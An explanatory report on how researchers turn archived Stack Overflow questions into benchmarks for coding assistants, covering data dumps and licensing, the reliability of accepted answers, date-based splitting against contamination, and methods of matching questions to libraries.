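# Using archived Stack Overflow questions to test coding assistants: selection, filtering and division by date

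## What is the Stack Overflow archive, and how does a question become a test?

Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer website for programmers. It opened in 2008 and belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of similar sites on other subjects. Programmers post problems, other programmers answer them, and the company behind the site publishes the text of both in bulk. By January 2026 this archive held more than 24 million questions. Researchers who study AI coding assistants (language models that write, explain and repair code) take samples from the archive and put the questions to the models. A set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the replies is called a benchmark. A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark's makers kept, which years the questions came from, and what the makers counted as a good reply.

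### How the site works

A question has a title and a description of the problem, often with the code that failed and its error message. The asker adds tags, which are topic labels such as "python" or "pandas" (a Python library for handling tables of data). Other users write answers. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

The asker can also accept an answer, which puts a tick beside it. According to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for questions about itself, the tick marks the answer that solved the asker's problem or dealt with it most thoroughly. A question can have only one accepted answer at a time. The asker must wait 15 minutes after posting the question before accepting an answer, can move or remove the tick at any time after that, and can accept their own answer once the question is 48 hours old. Askers are advised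 to pick whichever answer was most helpful "to you, personally". Some users object in the comments there that a different answer may be the best reply to the question as written.

Many askers never return to tick the answer they accept. In *OK, now define answered* (2008), Stack Overflow called it "totally unrealistic" to expect every asker to do so. For its own statistics, it instead counted a question as answered if at least one answer had an upvote or the asker's tick. A missing tick is therefore weak evidence that nobody solved the problem.

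Programmers also ask the same questions repeatedly. Experienced users can close a question as a duplicate when another question would have the same answers. Under guidance on Meta Stack Exchange, posts that differ only in a few numbers or variable names are duplicates. Users usually close the newer post, though the general rule is to keep the one with the better answers open. A closed duplicate takes no new answers and links to the other question. Most closed duplicates stay on the site because people search for the same problem in different words. The archive therefore contains many rewordings of the same problems, and a test question posted last year may duplicate one from ten years earlier.

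Deletion takes a post out of public view. Authors, moderators, groups of high-ranking users and an automatic clean-up script can all delete posts. According to Meta Stack Exchange, the script removes unanswered questions with a negative score after 30 days, and those with a score of zero after 365 days if they drew fewer than 1.5 views a day and fewer than two comments. After nine days, it also removes questions that users closed for reasons other than duplication, if neither the question nor any answer has a positive score. An accepted answer protects a question from all of these rules.

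The downloadable archive does not include deleted posts, and its most recent year has been through less clean-up than earlier years. In January 2026, a question from June 2025 with no votes or answers was still too recent for the 365-day deletion rule, while a similar question from June 2020 had probably been deleted.

### What the download contains

Since 2009, Stack Exchange has released data dumps, which are downloadable files of all its users' public posts as they stood on a snapshot date. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) describes a quarterly release with a separate archive for each site. Each archive has tables of posts, users, votes, comments, badges, edit history and links between posts. The company removes private data before release.

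*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of the Stack Overflow dump updated on 6 January 2026 and counted 24,178,621 questions, of which 12,392,896 (51%) had an accepted answer. Most benchmark makers start from the questions with accepted answers. The other 11.8 million include some that nobody answered and some with good answers that the asker never accepted.

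Researchers can also query the posts online through the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public web page that runs searches written in the database language SQL. Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016) describes it as essentially a copy of the sites' own databases, refreshed weekly, without email addresses or users' voting behaviour. It includes some tables that the company leaves out of the dump to keep the download small, such as limited information about deleted posts. According to Meta Stack Exchange, the Explorer's results lag behind the live site and its data differ from the public dump.

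The important difference for a benchmark is that a dump doesn't change, so two teams that use the same dump start from the same posts. The same query in the Data Explorer can return different questions in March and June, because votes accumulate, askers change which answer they accept, and questions are deleted.

### Licence and access

Contributors' posts carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. It requires attribution ("BY") and requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to do so under the same terms ("SA", or share-alike). In 2014 Stack Overflow said that attribution meant showing that the text comes from Stack Exchange, linking to the original question or answer, naming the authors, and linking to their user pages. The licence allows commercial use. For years anyone could download the files without an account from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library.

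AI companies' demand for training data interrupted the releases. The dump due in June 2023 did not appear, and when users asked why, the company said it had stopped the release until it could put "guardrails in place" against AI companies, DevClass reported. It resumed the dumps on 14 June after pressure from several sides, according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, a page kept by volunteers who preserve websites.

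A year later, on 12 July 2024, the company announced that it would stop supplying the Internet Archive and offer the files only through the settings page of a logged-in user's account. Its first stated reason, as quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024), was "to put commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers" (LLM stands for large language model). The last official release on the Internet Archive dates from April 2024.

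Before downloading, users must now declare that the file is for their own use and that their projects with it do not involve training an LLM. Under the declaration, which Archive Team reproduces, the company may refuse future dumps to a user who passes the file on for such training. Critics replied that CC BY-SA 4.0 forbids additional restrictions, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. One prominent contributor complained that the company was still selling the same data to AI developers and only wanted to stop them from getting it free. The company had announced partnerships with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May.

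A benchmark builder can honestly sign the declaration, because testing a model is different from training one. Stack Overflow also wrote in *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) that academic institutions wanting data for research should not have their legitimate activities restricted. However, a research team that publishes its benchmark's questions and answers together puts another copy of them on the open web, where developers may collect it for the next training run.

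Volunteers now upload each new dump to the Internet Archive themselves. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) covers the whole network, takes up 91.6 gigabytes and holds posts up to the last day of 2025. The volunteers report that Stack Exchange began planting false entries in the files as a watermark, starting with the dump of 30 June 2025. They had found none in the December copy when they posted it. They keep a public list of known false entries, which anyone using an affected release would need to filter out. They also note that each entry records its exact licence, since the terms depend on the date of the post.

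### Why researchers use it

Writing test questions for coding assistants takes a lot of work. HumanEval, the best-known older benchmark, has only 164 Python exercises. Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) point out in *StackEval* that these exercises have been public since 2021 and have probably entered the training data of later models. The Stack Overflow archive has far more questions, written by people who needed the answers.

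Such questions are also longer and messier than invented ones. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with the short search-box queries that fill many earlier datasets. Its own questions average between 350 and 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Code appears in 83% of its questions about LangChain, a library for building applications on language models.

About half the questions have an accepted answer, meaning one that the asker found good enough, so researchers don't have to write model answers for them. The accepted answer usually serves as the reference answer, which is the solution used for comparison.

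Each post also has a date, which can be compared with a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested had cutoffs from April 2024 to January 2026, though for six of them the developer had published no date and the researchers had to ask the model. If a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data, the benchmark is contaminated, and the model may be reproducing a solution from that data. Anyone could download the archive for 15 years, so any question older than the cutoff is probably contaminated. Questions posted after the cutoff are safer but scarce, because programmers posted roughly a tenth as many questions in 2025 as in 2020.

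Researchers keep old and new questions apart by sorting them into strata, groups that they sample or analyse separately. A stratum might contain all questions from one year or all questions about one library.

Six datasets built in this way come up repeatedly:

- DS-1000 consists of a thousand data-science problems in Python, adapted from Stack Overflow and graded by running the model's code.
- InfiBench takes free-form questions from the site in a range of programming languages.
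- StackEval has 925 questions in 25 languages, posted between January 2018 and September 2023, and its companion StackUnseen collects questions posted since then.
- FreshStack covers five recent topics, from LangChain to the game engine Godot 4, and mainly tests whether search systems can find the technical documents that a good answer needs.
- StackRepoQA links questions to the open-source software projects they concern.
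- PinTrace, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, has 1,000 Python questions from 2020 to 2025 and measures whether the library versions a model recommends are secure and work with its code.

### From post to test item

StackEval uses one of the simplest methods for turning a post into a test. Shah and colleagues give "How does the yield keyword work in Python?" as an example of a conceptual question. A Python function that contains the word "yield" produces its results one at a time and pauses in between, while an ordinary function finishes its work and returns once.

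A Stack Overflow question has to pass several filters before it can become a test item. The question and its accepted answer each need at least one upvote. Shah and colleagues discard the pair if either part contains an image or a link, or if the text exceeds 16,000 characters. They then use tags such as "python" to sort the questions by programming language, and sample from each language according to its popularity in Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, labels each question by type and difficulty. The researchers use these labels only for later analysis, not to select questions. Finally, people check that each question is clear, realistic and technically accurate.

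The model under test then receives the question without added instructions or the accepted answer. Shah and colleagues set the model to give nearly the same reply each time and limit the reply to 2,048 tokens.

An LLM judge, a second language model, reads the question, the accepted answer and the new reply, then awards the reply 0 to 3 points. A reply that explained the pausing correctly, with a short working example, would earn a 2 or a 3, meaning that the asker could get on with their work. A reply that described the pausing but claimed that the function's code starts running as soon as it is called might get a 1, for a useful answer with a serious mistake, because Python actually waits until something requests the first value. A reply that treated "yield" as the same as "return" would get 0. A model's final result is the percentage of its replies that score 2 or 3, which the benchmark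 counts as acceptable.

FreshStack would exclude this post because it uses only questions tagged with one of its five topics. For each question it includes, GPT-4o, another language model, breaks the question and its accepted answer into about three essential facts. The benchmark then checks whether the documents a search system finds support those facts.

PinTrace would probably reject the post as well. Wang and colleagues require the accepted answer to contain working Python code that imports at least one third-party library (reusable code installed separately from the language), and "yield" is part of Python itself. They send the model the text of each qualifying question and tell it to state the version of every library it uses. They then look up those versions in a public catalogue of releases and a database of known security flaws, and test whether they install and are compatible with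 the code. They use the accepted answer to help select questions, but not to grade the model's responses.

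## Is an accepted answer a sound standard?

Many benchmark makers treat the accepted answer as correct, although acceptance shows only that the asker was satisfied. They usually also apply other filters, which vary a good deal between datasets.

### How three datasets narrow the archive

For *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted data-science problems they could grade by running code. For *InfiBench*, Li, Geng and colleagues wanted questions of any type, and for *StackEval*, Shah and colleagues wanted wide coverage of programming languages. All three teams required an accepted answer and added their own conditions.

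| | DS-1000 | StackEval | InfiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Stack Overflow tags for seven Python libraries | Stack Overflow and other Stack Exchange sites, such as Ask Ubuntu | All of Stack Overflow up to 14 June 2023 |
| Answers | Accepted answer | Accepted answer with at least one upvote | Accepted answer, and at least three answers with positive votes |
| Votes on the question | At least 1; more for older pandas and TensorFlow questions | At least 1 | No minimum |
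| Views | At least 1,000; more for older pandas and TensorFlow questions | No minimum | A minimum that rises steeply with age |
| Text | No fixed limit | No images or links; at most 16,000 characters | No fixed limit |
| Work by hand | Scoring, rewriting, writing tests | Review of each question | Selection, paraphrasing, writing grading criteria |
| Final size | 451 original questions, expanded to 1,000 problems | 925 questions | 234 questions |

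For DS-1000, the first round of filters left about 61,000 questions across the six libraries for which the paper gives counts, including 26,248 about pandas. Older questions have had longer to collect votes and views, so a single threshold would select mostly older ones. Lai and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each year for pandas and TensorFlow (a machine-learning library). A pandas question needed 50 votes and 5,000 views if it was from 2012, four votes and 1,000 views if it was from 2017, and one vote and 1,000 views if it was from 2021. About 11,000 pandas questions passed.

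The team then drew 4,500 questions at random, with a set number for each library, and scored them by hand. Annotators looked for questions that were useful, clearly described and possible to test, with example inputs and outputs. They also preferred questions they thought would be hard for a model. They dropped more than half of the questions because the asker wanted an explanation of an algorithm or other general information, which running code can't grade. Because of the preference for hard questions, a model's score on DS-1000 is probably lower than its success rate on ordinary pandas questions would be.

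Li and colleagues began with 23.54 million questions, of which 1,090,238 (under 5%) had an accepted answer and three answers with positive votes. They plotted the age of each question in days against the logarithm of its views, drew a straight line across the plot, and kept the 17,402 questions above it. Because the views were on a logarithmic scale, the number required grew exponentially with age. If the logarithm is the natural one, the requirement doubled roughly every 200 days, from about 150 views for a brand-new question to about 4,900 at 1,000 days and about 163,000 at 2,000 days. Few questions gain views that fast, so this filter strongly favours recent ones.

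Li and colleagues could assign 13,854 of the remaining questions to a programming language they wanted to cover. Five specialists from their company chose 270 of these, following quotas for each subject area and language. The team reached the final set of 234 by trying the questions on more than 30 models, removing questions with faulty grading criteria, and dropping three languages that had too few questions left.

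As a side effect, StackEval's text rules reject even good answers that link to the official documentation, as well as questions that include a screenshot of a chart or page layout. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the material had already been selected on the site, since moderators exclude exploratory and subjective questions and voters prefer short, practical answers about popular technologies.

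### What the tick certifies

*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) openly gives the usual defence of accepted answers. Its dataset, StackRepoQA, has 1,318 questions with accepted answers, which were not checked for technical correctness. In line with earlier research, the paper treats acceptance as a "practical proxy for correctness" and says that it reflects community validation and the asker's satisfaction. The claim about satisfaction is safer than the one about community validation, since the asker alone decides which answer to accept.

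Acceptance is some evidence that an answer works, because askers can try the code in their own program and see whether the error goes away. Later readers can't check this as well. But askers learn nothing about inputs they didn't try, and they may accept an answer that fails a requirement they wrote down carelessly and don't care about.

An accepted answer can work and still be insecure. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) examined 1,429 answers containing Java code for encryption, secure connections and similar tasks. The researchers labelled the code by hand and found that 644 of the answers (45%) were insecure. The rate was also 45% both for accepted answers (239 of 536) and for the rest (405 of 893), so acceptance did not help distinguish secure answers from insecure ones in this sample.

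When a program can't verify a server's certificate and refuses to connect, a common answer is code that accepts every certificate. The error disappears and the asker accepts the answer, but the connection loses the protection the check provided.

Votes and views would not have identified the secure answers either. Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones, and their pages had about twice as many views. A few very popular posts probably explain most of that gap, because rank-based tests found no significant difference in score and only a negligible one in views. The researchers labelled only code that had near-copies elsewhere on the site, so the 45% figure may not hold for Java security answers in general. This limitation affects the comparison between accepted and other answers less, because both groups came from the same sample.

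The posts in that study date from 2017 or earlier, but newer data shows little sign of improvement. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated two other studies of Java code that misuses encryption, using the September 2023 data dump, and got similar results. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few users have the expertise to find and fix such faults.

### Answers that go out of date

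An answer that was correct when the asker accepted it can also become wrong a few years later. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) searched the August 2017 dump for answers whose content a commenter had called "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". It excluded cases where the same word appeared in the question or in any answer, because the topic itself might be old software. This left 52,177 answers. In a random sample of 669 checked by hand, 75% were obsolete.

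Accepted answers made up 44.1% of the answers flagged in a comment. Editors changed at most 30.7% of these accepted answers after the comment appeared, compared with at most 24.8% of the flagged answers that had not been accepted. Both figures are upper limits because some edits may have had nothing to do with the comment. Zhang and colleagues found no asker in the whole set who accepted a different answer after the comment.

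The study can't show what share of all accepted answers are obsolete, because it includes only those that drew a suitable comment. The 52,177 flagged answers are about 0.2% of the 23 million then on the site, and many other obsolete answers must have drawn no such comment. Some of the flagged answers fail outright, but others are still usable, because a solution for an old version of a library may work for people who have that version.

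Users posted 58.4% of the flagged comments within 24 hours of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that those answers were probably already obsolete when posted, for instance because the person answering didn't know that a function had been replaced. Restricting a benchmark to recent questions would therefore exclude only some of the obsolete answers. The risk also varies by subject. Answers about Android and Node.js (a system for running JavaScript outside a browser) are among the most likely to become obsolete.

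### What comments and edits reveal

Readers often point out a fault in a comment, but the answer stays the same. Jallow and Bugiel counted about 3.1 million posts with at least one comment related to security. Only 98,139 of them, about 3%, also had an edit whose summary mentioned security. The true repair rate is higher, because editors left the summary blank on more than two thirds of all code edits.

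An automatic checker found possible security weaknesses in 30,254 pieces of C and C++ code from answers in the June 2022 Stack Overflow dump. Nobody had ever revised 24,388 of them (80.6%), and 93% of the flagged pieces already had a weakness in their first version. Such checkers raise false alarms, and the totals depend on which version of the checker is used.

*Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which nearly a third of comments that called for a change did not lead to one. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that used a function called getToken remained unrevised for years after a commenter pointed out that the function was deprecated.

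A benchmark that copies only the accepted answer leaves out comments warning that the answer is obsolete. The data dump includes the comments, so a team could search them for the four phrases that Zhang and colleagues used and have a person check the matches. At 75% accuracy, the search is good enough to find possibly obsolete answers, but it will miss every obsolete answer that nobody commented on.

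Edits cause a different problem, because the same accepted answer may differ between dumps. Jallow and Bugiel describe a piece of code posted in January 2013 with three security weaknesses. All three were still there in the December 2018 data, but by July 2020 an editor had fixed two. The researchers also repeated six published security studies on newer data, including two on Java encryption, and four of the six gave significantly different results. A benchmark's documentation should therefore give the dump's date as well as the question IDs.

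### Which questions drop out

Requiring an accepted answer removes about half the archive, including the problems that nobody could solve. Unanswered questions can also serve as tests, but they need another method of grading. InfiBench is much stricter and requires three well-received answers. This excludes any problem that only one person on the site understood, however good that person's answer was. The remaining questions are more likely to be common ones with several known solutions, and models probably do better on them than on the full range.

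Requiring a minimum number of votes and views favours older posts, and DS-1000 shows how hard this is to correct. Even with lower thresholds for recent years, 2,483 pandas questions from 2017 passed, compared with 225 from 2021 and eight from 2022. The drop for 2022 is partly due to the team collecting its data before the year ended. The steep fall in new questions after ChatGPT's release came too late to explain the rest. Lai and colleagues always required at least 1,000 views, which a question rarely gets in its first few months.

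Acceptance also takes time, because someone has to write an answer and the asker has to try it and then accept it. A question posted a week before the snapshot may already have a good answer that the asker hasn't accepted yet. Among questions with accepted answers, the newest in a dump will therefore include a larger share of quickly solved problems than those from two years earlier. That could raise a model's score on the newest questions and hide a weakness on recent material.

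A fixed waiting period would remove most of this difference. The dump gives the day of each vote and acceptance, so a team can count only those that arrived in, say, the first 90 days after posting, and leave out any question younger than that. Views can't be treated the same way because the dump gives only a running total, which is a good reason not to require a minimum number of views when comparing periods.

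### Answers written with AI

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some answers on Stack Overflow have come from language models. The site soon banned them, and a post cited in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) called the ban a "temporary policy". Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SOGPTSpotter* that the answers looked plausible but were often wrong, and that people could post them in large numbers without knowing enough to check them. The volunteers who review posts could not keep up. In one example, ChatGPT explains how to undo a change in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, with "git delete commit", a command that does not exist.

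Early research supported the site's concern. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Models have improved greatly since then, so that rate applies to answers from the first months after ChatGPT's release. More relevant to acceptance, participants in the user study overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time, and they preferred ChatGPT's answers in 35% of cases because these were thorough and well written. An asker who reads such an answer without running the code may well accept it.

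It is hard to establish how many answers since late 2022 came from a model. The dump has no label for them, and people who break the ban have reason not to mention it. Ma and colleagues built a program that detects ChatGPT's style, and moderators took down 47 posts after it flagged them as probable ChatGPT answers. This shows that some were on the site, but not what share they made up. To avoid this problem in their own examples of human writing, Ma and colleagues used only answers posted before December 2021.

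A benchmark maker can do the same, but only by giving up every recent question. DS-1000 avoids model-written answers because its questions are older than ChatGPT. InfiBench and StackEval both run into 2023, so a small part of each could contain such answers. StackUnseen's questions are later, so any of its answers could have come from a model. Questions posted after a model's training cutoff are the least likely to be contaminated, but their accepted answers are the most likely to come from an earlier model. If such an answer becomes the reference answer, the test partly measures whether the new model's answer matches the old one's.

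### Is acceptance worth keeping?

Acceptance is a very practical standard. The dump records it in a field, so selecting on it takes no extra work, the same rule applies to every question, and another team with the same dump will get the same list. Checking by hand is slower. The 1,000 problems in DS-1000 took five of its researchers about 1,200 hours, and nobody could check every question with an accepted answer that carefully.

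Acceptance is a less uniform standard than it first appears, because a different person decides which answer to accept for each question. A beginner may accept the first code that runs, while an experienced programmer may wait for a solution that is also fast and easy to maintain. Researchers can reproduce the set of accepted answers only if they use the same data dump.

InfiBench compares accepted answers with those chosen by another rule that is just as easy to apply, taking the answer with the most votes. Li and colleagues graded both kinds of answer by the criteria they had written for the models. Accepted answers scored 52.90% and top-voted answers 56.28%. These scores don't measure the share of answers that are correct, because specialists had reworded the questions, and some criteria required a reply to fill in a template or pass a test that the original author never saw. Both sets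 of answers were graded under these conditions, though, and the accepted ones scored slightly lower. On 234 questions, a gap of three points is too small to prove that votes are the better guide, but it doesn't support preferring the accepted answer.

How much these problems matter depends on what a team uses the tick for. The tick is a fairly good way to find questions that have some workable solution, and Wang and colleagues use it only for this in PinTrace. It is much less reliable as an answer key. StackEval also requires the accepted answer to have an upvote, which adds a second opinion without extra work, but the security results suggest that voters miss many of the same faults as askers.

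Lai and colleagues built a more dependable answer key for DS-1000 by drawing on several highly voted replies for each problem, editing the code until it ran, and having at least three people who knew the library review the result. In one pandas question, the asker wanted to find a column whose name contained "spike" but was not exactly "spike". The answer with the most votes ignored the second condition, so the team had to correct it by hand.

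## How are questions matched to a programming domain or library?

The data dump has no field for the library or project a question is about, so researchers infer it from the tags the asker chose, names in the text, or import statements in the code. Each method misses some relevant questions and includes some irrelevant ones.

### Tags

Zhang and colleagues explain that askers must give each question one to five tags. Selecting by tag takes little work, and another team can repeat the selection exactly on the same dump.

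Thakur and colleagues chose FreshStack's five topics by tag. They looked for topics that had appeared on Stack Overflow since 2023 and had at least 50 posts, sorted them by number of posts, and picked five from different areas of programming. LangChain had the most posts of the five. The others were Laravel 10 and 11 (for web servers), Angular 16 to 18 (for web pages), Godot 4, and versions 7 and 8 of YOLO, which detects objects in images. The team then kept questions from the October 2024 dump that had the right tag and an accepted answer. Later filtering left 672 questions, ranging from 203 about LangChain to 57 about YOLO.

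This method works well only if askers tag their questions fully. FreshStack would miss a LangChain question tagged only "python" and "chatbot", for example. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (2025), which also collected its questions by tag, warns that incomplete tagging can hide relevant posts and that the researchers' own experience can influence which tags they search for. The risk of missing posts is probably greatest for new subjects, where askers haven't yet settled on a tag.

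A tag can also be correct without identifying the source of the problem. In one of FreshStack's LangChain questions, working code failed because Chroma, a separate database library, had changed the kind of function it accepted. To cover such cases, Thakur and colleagues used the tags that often appeared alongside each topic's tag to decide which projects' documents to include. Their LangChain collection draws on ten code repositories, including Chroma's.

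Broad tags, such as those for a programming language, give little information about libraries. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025), which studied the libraries that models recommend, used language tags to select the 112 Python questions among StackEval's 925. The researchers still had to read the import statements in the models' code to find out which libraries it used.

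### Searching for a project's name

Many projects have no tag of their own, but a text search can find questions about them. Alebachew and colleagues used text search to build StackRepoQA. In June 2025 they searched GitHub for Java projects with at least 20 contributors, 1,000 commits and 10 megabytes of files, and at least one commit in the past year. They removed tutorials and other repositories without source code. They also removed projects whose names were dictionary words, because a search for a project such as "Storm" would also find questions about weather data.

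This left 420 projects. A search for their names in the April 2025 dump returned 233,175 candidate questions, an average of 555 per project. The team drew seven to ten questions with accepted answers for each project and dropped any project with fewer than seven. The result was 1,318 questions about 134 projects.

A developer with more than 15 years of Java experience then read every question and judged 249 of them (19%) unrelated to the project, even though dictionary words had already been removed. Two other reviewers checked a random fifth of the questions and agreed with every judgment. The share of unrelated questions among all 233,175 candidates could be quite different, because the sample included about the same number of questions from each project. It would be higher if a few ambiguous names produced most of the candidates.

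Alebachew and colleagues kept the unrelated questions but marked them, so their effect on the results can be seen. On a subset of 482 questions, two models answering from memory averaged 6.73 out of 10 on related questions and 7.27 on unrelated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the models could also search the project's source code, they averaged 6.07 on related questions and 5.43 on unrelated ones. For an unrelated question, the search could only return code from the wrong project. A benchmark with undetected mismatches would therefore make such a search tool look worse than it is.

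Name searches can also miss questions in which the asker abbreviates the library's name or pastes an error message without naming the library that produced it. Estimating how many questions a search missed is harder than counting false matches, because someone has to read a sample of the posts it did not return.

### Reading the import statements

A Python program has to import a library before using it, usually in a line near the top such as "import pandas". Code is therefore more direct evidence than a tag or a name in the text. Wang and colleagues selected the questions for PinTrace in this way, with six conditions:

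1. The question has an accepted answer.
2. The accepted answer contains at least one code block.
3. The code parses as Python, meaning that a program can break it down into valid Python statements.
4. The code imports at least one third-party library.
5. The question dates from between 1 January 2020 and 1 January 2026.
6. The library appears in Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), the study's database of security flaws.

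These conditions left 405,707 candidates, about 3% of questions with an accepted answer. Most of the excluded questions concern other programming languages or date from before 2020. Wang and colleagues drew their 1,000 questions from this pool, using a method that limits the share of the most popular libraries. The accepted answers to those questions import 267 third-party libraries.

Parsing is stricter than searching for the word "import", which also appears in ordinary sentences and in other languages. It rules out pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), operating system commands and code with syntax errors. It also rules out some useful answers, such as code copied from an interactive Python session with the ">>>" prompt at the start of each line, or a fragment of a function copied with its first line indented.

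Answers that leave out the import are probably a bigger loss. Someone who has already loaded pandas may need only one corrected line, and an experienced user will often post just that line. The line parses but contains no import, so the question fails the fourth condition. PinTrace therefore favours complete programs over small repairs to existing code. Half of its accepted answers have 16 or more lines of code.

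Import statements can also match a question to too many libraries. PinTrace's accepted answers import 1.6 third-party libraries on average, and 46% import at least two. Some of these libraries have only a minor role, such as when an answer to a pandas question uses numpy (a library for numerical work) to create a few rows of sample data. The dataset's 123 numpy tasks are those whose accepted answers import numpy, and some may not be about numpy.

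A team that needs precise matches can combine the methods, for example by requiring both a pandas tag and a pandas import, and then check a random sample by hand. If about a fifth of the matches are wrong, as in StackRepoQA, a sample of 200 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

### From import name to package name

A library's name in code can differ from the name programmers use to install it. Python users get most third-party libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and vulnerability databases list them under their PyPI names. The image library Pillow is "pillow" on PyPI, but programmers import it as "PIL". Similarly, they import the machine-learning library scikit-learn as "sklearn". A program that looked up "PIL" in a vulnerability database would find no record of Pillow's flaws.

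The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that a package's name on PyPI matches its import name by convention, which PyPI doesn't enforce. Pillow began as a modified copy of an older library, PIL, and kept its import name so that existing programs would still work. Package names on PyPI are unique, but several packages can provide the same import name, and one package can provide several import names. The attrs package, for example, provides both "attrs" and "attr".

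*ModuleGuard* (2024) compared the latest versions of 424,408 PyPI projects and found that 91,134 (21%) contained a module, or code file, with the same name and location as one in another project. But only 7% of all the modules had such a match, so many of these projects may share just a file or two.

Wang and colleagues translate import names into package names with a list from pipreqs, a tool that identifies which packages a program needs. Volunteers maintain the list, which covers 1,157 widely used packages whose two names differ, but it may omit less common ones. The list also doesn't show which package an asker had installed when several provide the same import name.

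Latendresse and colleagues looked names up on PyPI without such a list. The models' answers to the 112 StackEval questions imported 87 libraries, and four of the names matched neither PyPI nor Python's standard library. Three were ordinary aliases: "cv2" for opencv-python, "yaml" for PyYAML and "dateutil" for python-dateutil. The fourth, "client", was part of a larger package.

False matches are harder to notice, because the lookup appears to succeed. On PyPI, "sklearn" is a deprecated package with no declared licence, so the study at first recorded scikit-learn as having no licence. The models also used "myapp" as a placeholder for the user's own program, and PyPI has a test package with that name. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) describes a similar case, in which the package requirements-parser provides a module called "requirements", but an unrelated package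 has that name on PyPI.

Human answers have the same problem. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) counted 15,207 imports in the accepted answers to 10,000 Stack Overflow questions. They could not match 1,778 of these (12%) to the standard library or PyPI. A filter that discarded every unmatched name would lose many questions about real libraries.

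Package developers may eventually make such lists less necessary. *PEP 794* (Cannon, 2025), which the Python community has approved, proposed a standard field in which a package declares its import names. However, the field is optional, and no tool for building packages supported it in November 2025, according to a blog post by jcgoran (2025). Many archived questions also concern old releases, which will lack this information unless someone adds it.

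### How the filter limits the claim

Wang and colleagues required a library with a recorded vulnerability because a library missing from the database would look safe whichever version a model chose. When they asked for a version number beside each import, the models gave at least one version with a known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks, depending on the model.

These rates don't describe Python libraries in general, because PinTrace covers only 267 of the more than 600,000 packages on PyPI, and all 267 have at least one recorded flaw. A package with no recorded flaws may be secure, or nobody may have examined it closely.

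The rates may be more accurate for everyday programming tasks, because programmers often reuse the same well-known libraries. Wang and colleagues also used BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises with automatic tests. Of its 813 exercises that import a third-party library, 724 (89%) import at least one in the vulnerability database. If Stack Overflow questions were similar, adding the excluded ones would lower a rate of 50% only to about 45%, even if none of them received a flawed version. This estimate is rough because PinTrace deliberately gives less common libraries extra weight.

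Identifying the library from the accepted answer also assumes that the answerer's choice of library defines the task. Suppose someone asks how to download a web page. PinTrace can include the question if the accepted answer uses the third-party requests library, but not if it uses urllib, which comes with Python, even though the asker wants the same thing in both cases.

Models often choose different libraries from the person who answered. In the 2024 study by Latendresse and colleagues, third-party libraries made up 39% of the imports in accepted answers and 48% of those in code by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. In PinTrace, newer models mentioned 2.3 to 4.8 third-party libraries per task, compared with the 1.6 that accepted answers import, although the higher figures may include repeats. Even when Wang and colleagues gave the models a list of libraries with safer versions, the models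 added others.

PinTrace selects questions by the libraries a person used, but the security result depends on the libraries the model uses. Anyone who wants results for a single library, such as Django, should group the replies by what the model imported. To test whether a model can use a particular library, it is safer to choose questions that already specify that library through a tag or an import in the asker's code.

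FreshStack has a different limit, which is that its scores apply only to well-documented problems in five fast-growing topics. Thakur and colleagues removed questions for which they found no relevant document (11.8% on average), then those where the documents didn't support every essential fact (another 34.2%). The remaining questions suit a test of search systems because the documents contain the information needed to answer them. But the filter probably removes many questions whose answers came from someone's experience and appear in no manual, and programmers need a site like Stack Overflow most for those questions.

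### Missing context

Even a correctly matched question may lack information needed to answer it. Askers don't always give the version of the library or of Python, and the correct code can depend on both. FreshStack narrows the range of versions by choosing topics such as Angular 16 to 18. However, its documents come from the latest copy of each project, so they may not support an answer that was right for an earlier version, and the filter would then remove the question.

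The Python version alone can change a result substantially. Wang and colleagues took code and library versions that models had produced for BigCodeBench and tested them under several Python releases. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 91% of the tasks passed the compatibility check under Python 3.10, but only 34% passed under Python 3.12. Python 3.12 no longer includes distutils, which many old library versions need during installation. PinTrace's main results use Python 3.12, regardless of which release the person asking the question used in 2020 or 2021.

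Matching a question to a repository can also leave out the asker's own project files. In one StackRepoQA question, a Java program fails to insert data into the Cassandra database through a server built with the Dropwizard framework. Alebachew and colleagues note that answering it requires knowledge of the source code, the database's configuration and how the parts interact. The Cassandra or Dropwizard repository supplies some of this, but not the asker's own files. A match on the project's name doesn't show which release the asker was using either.

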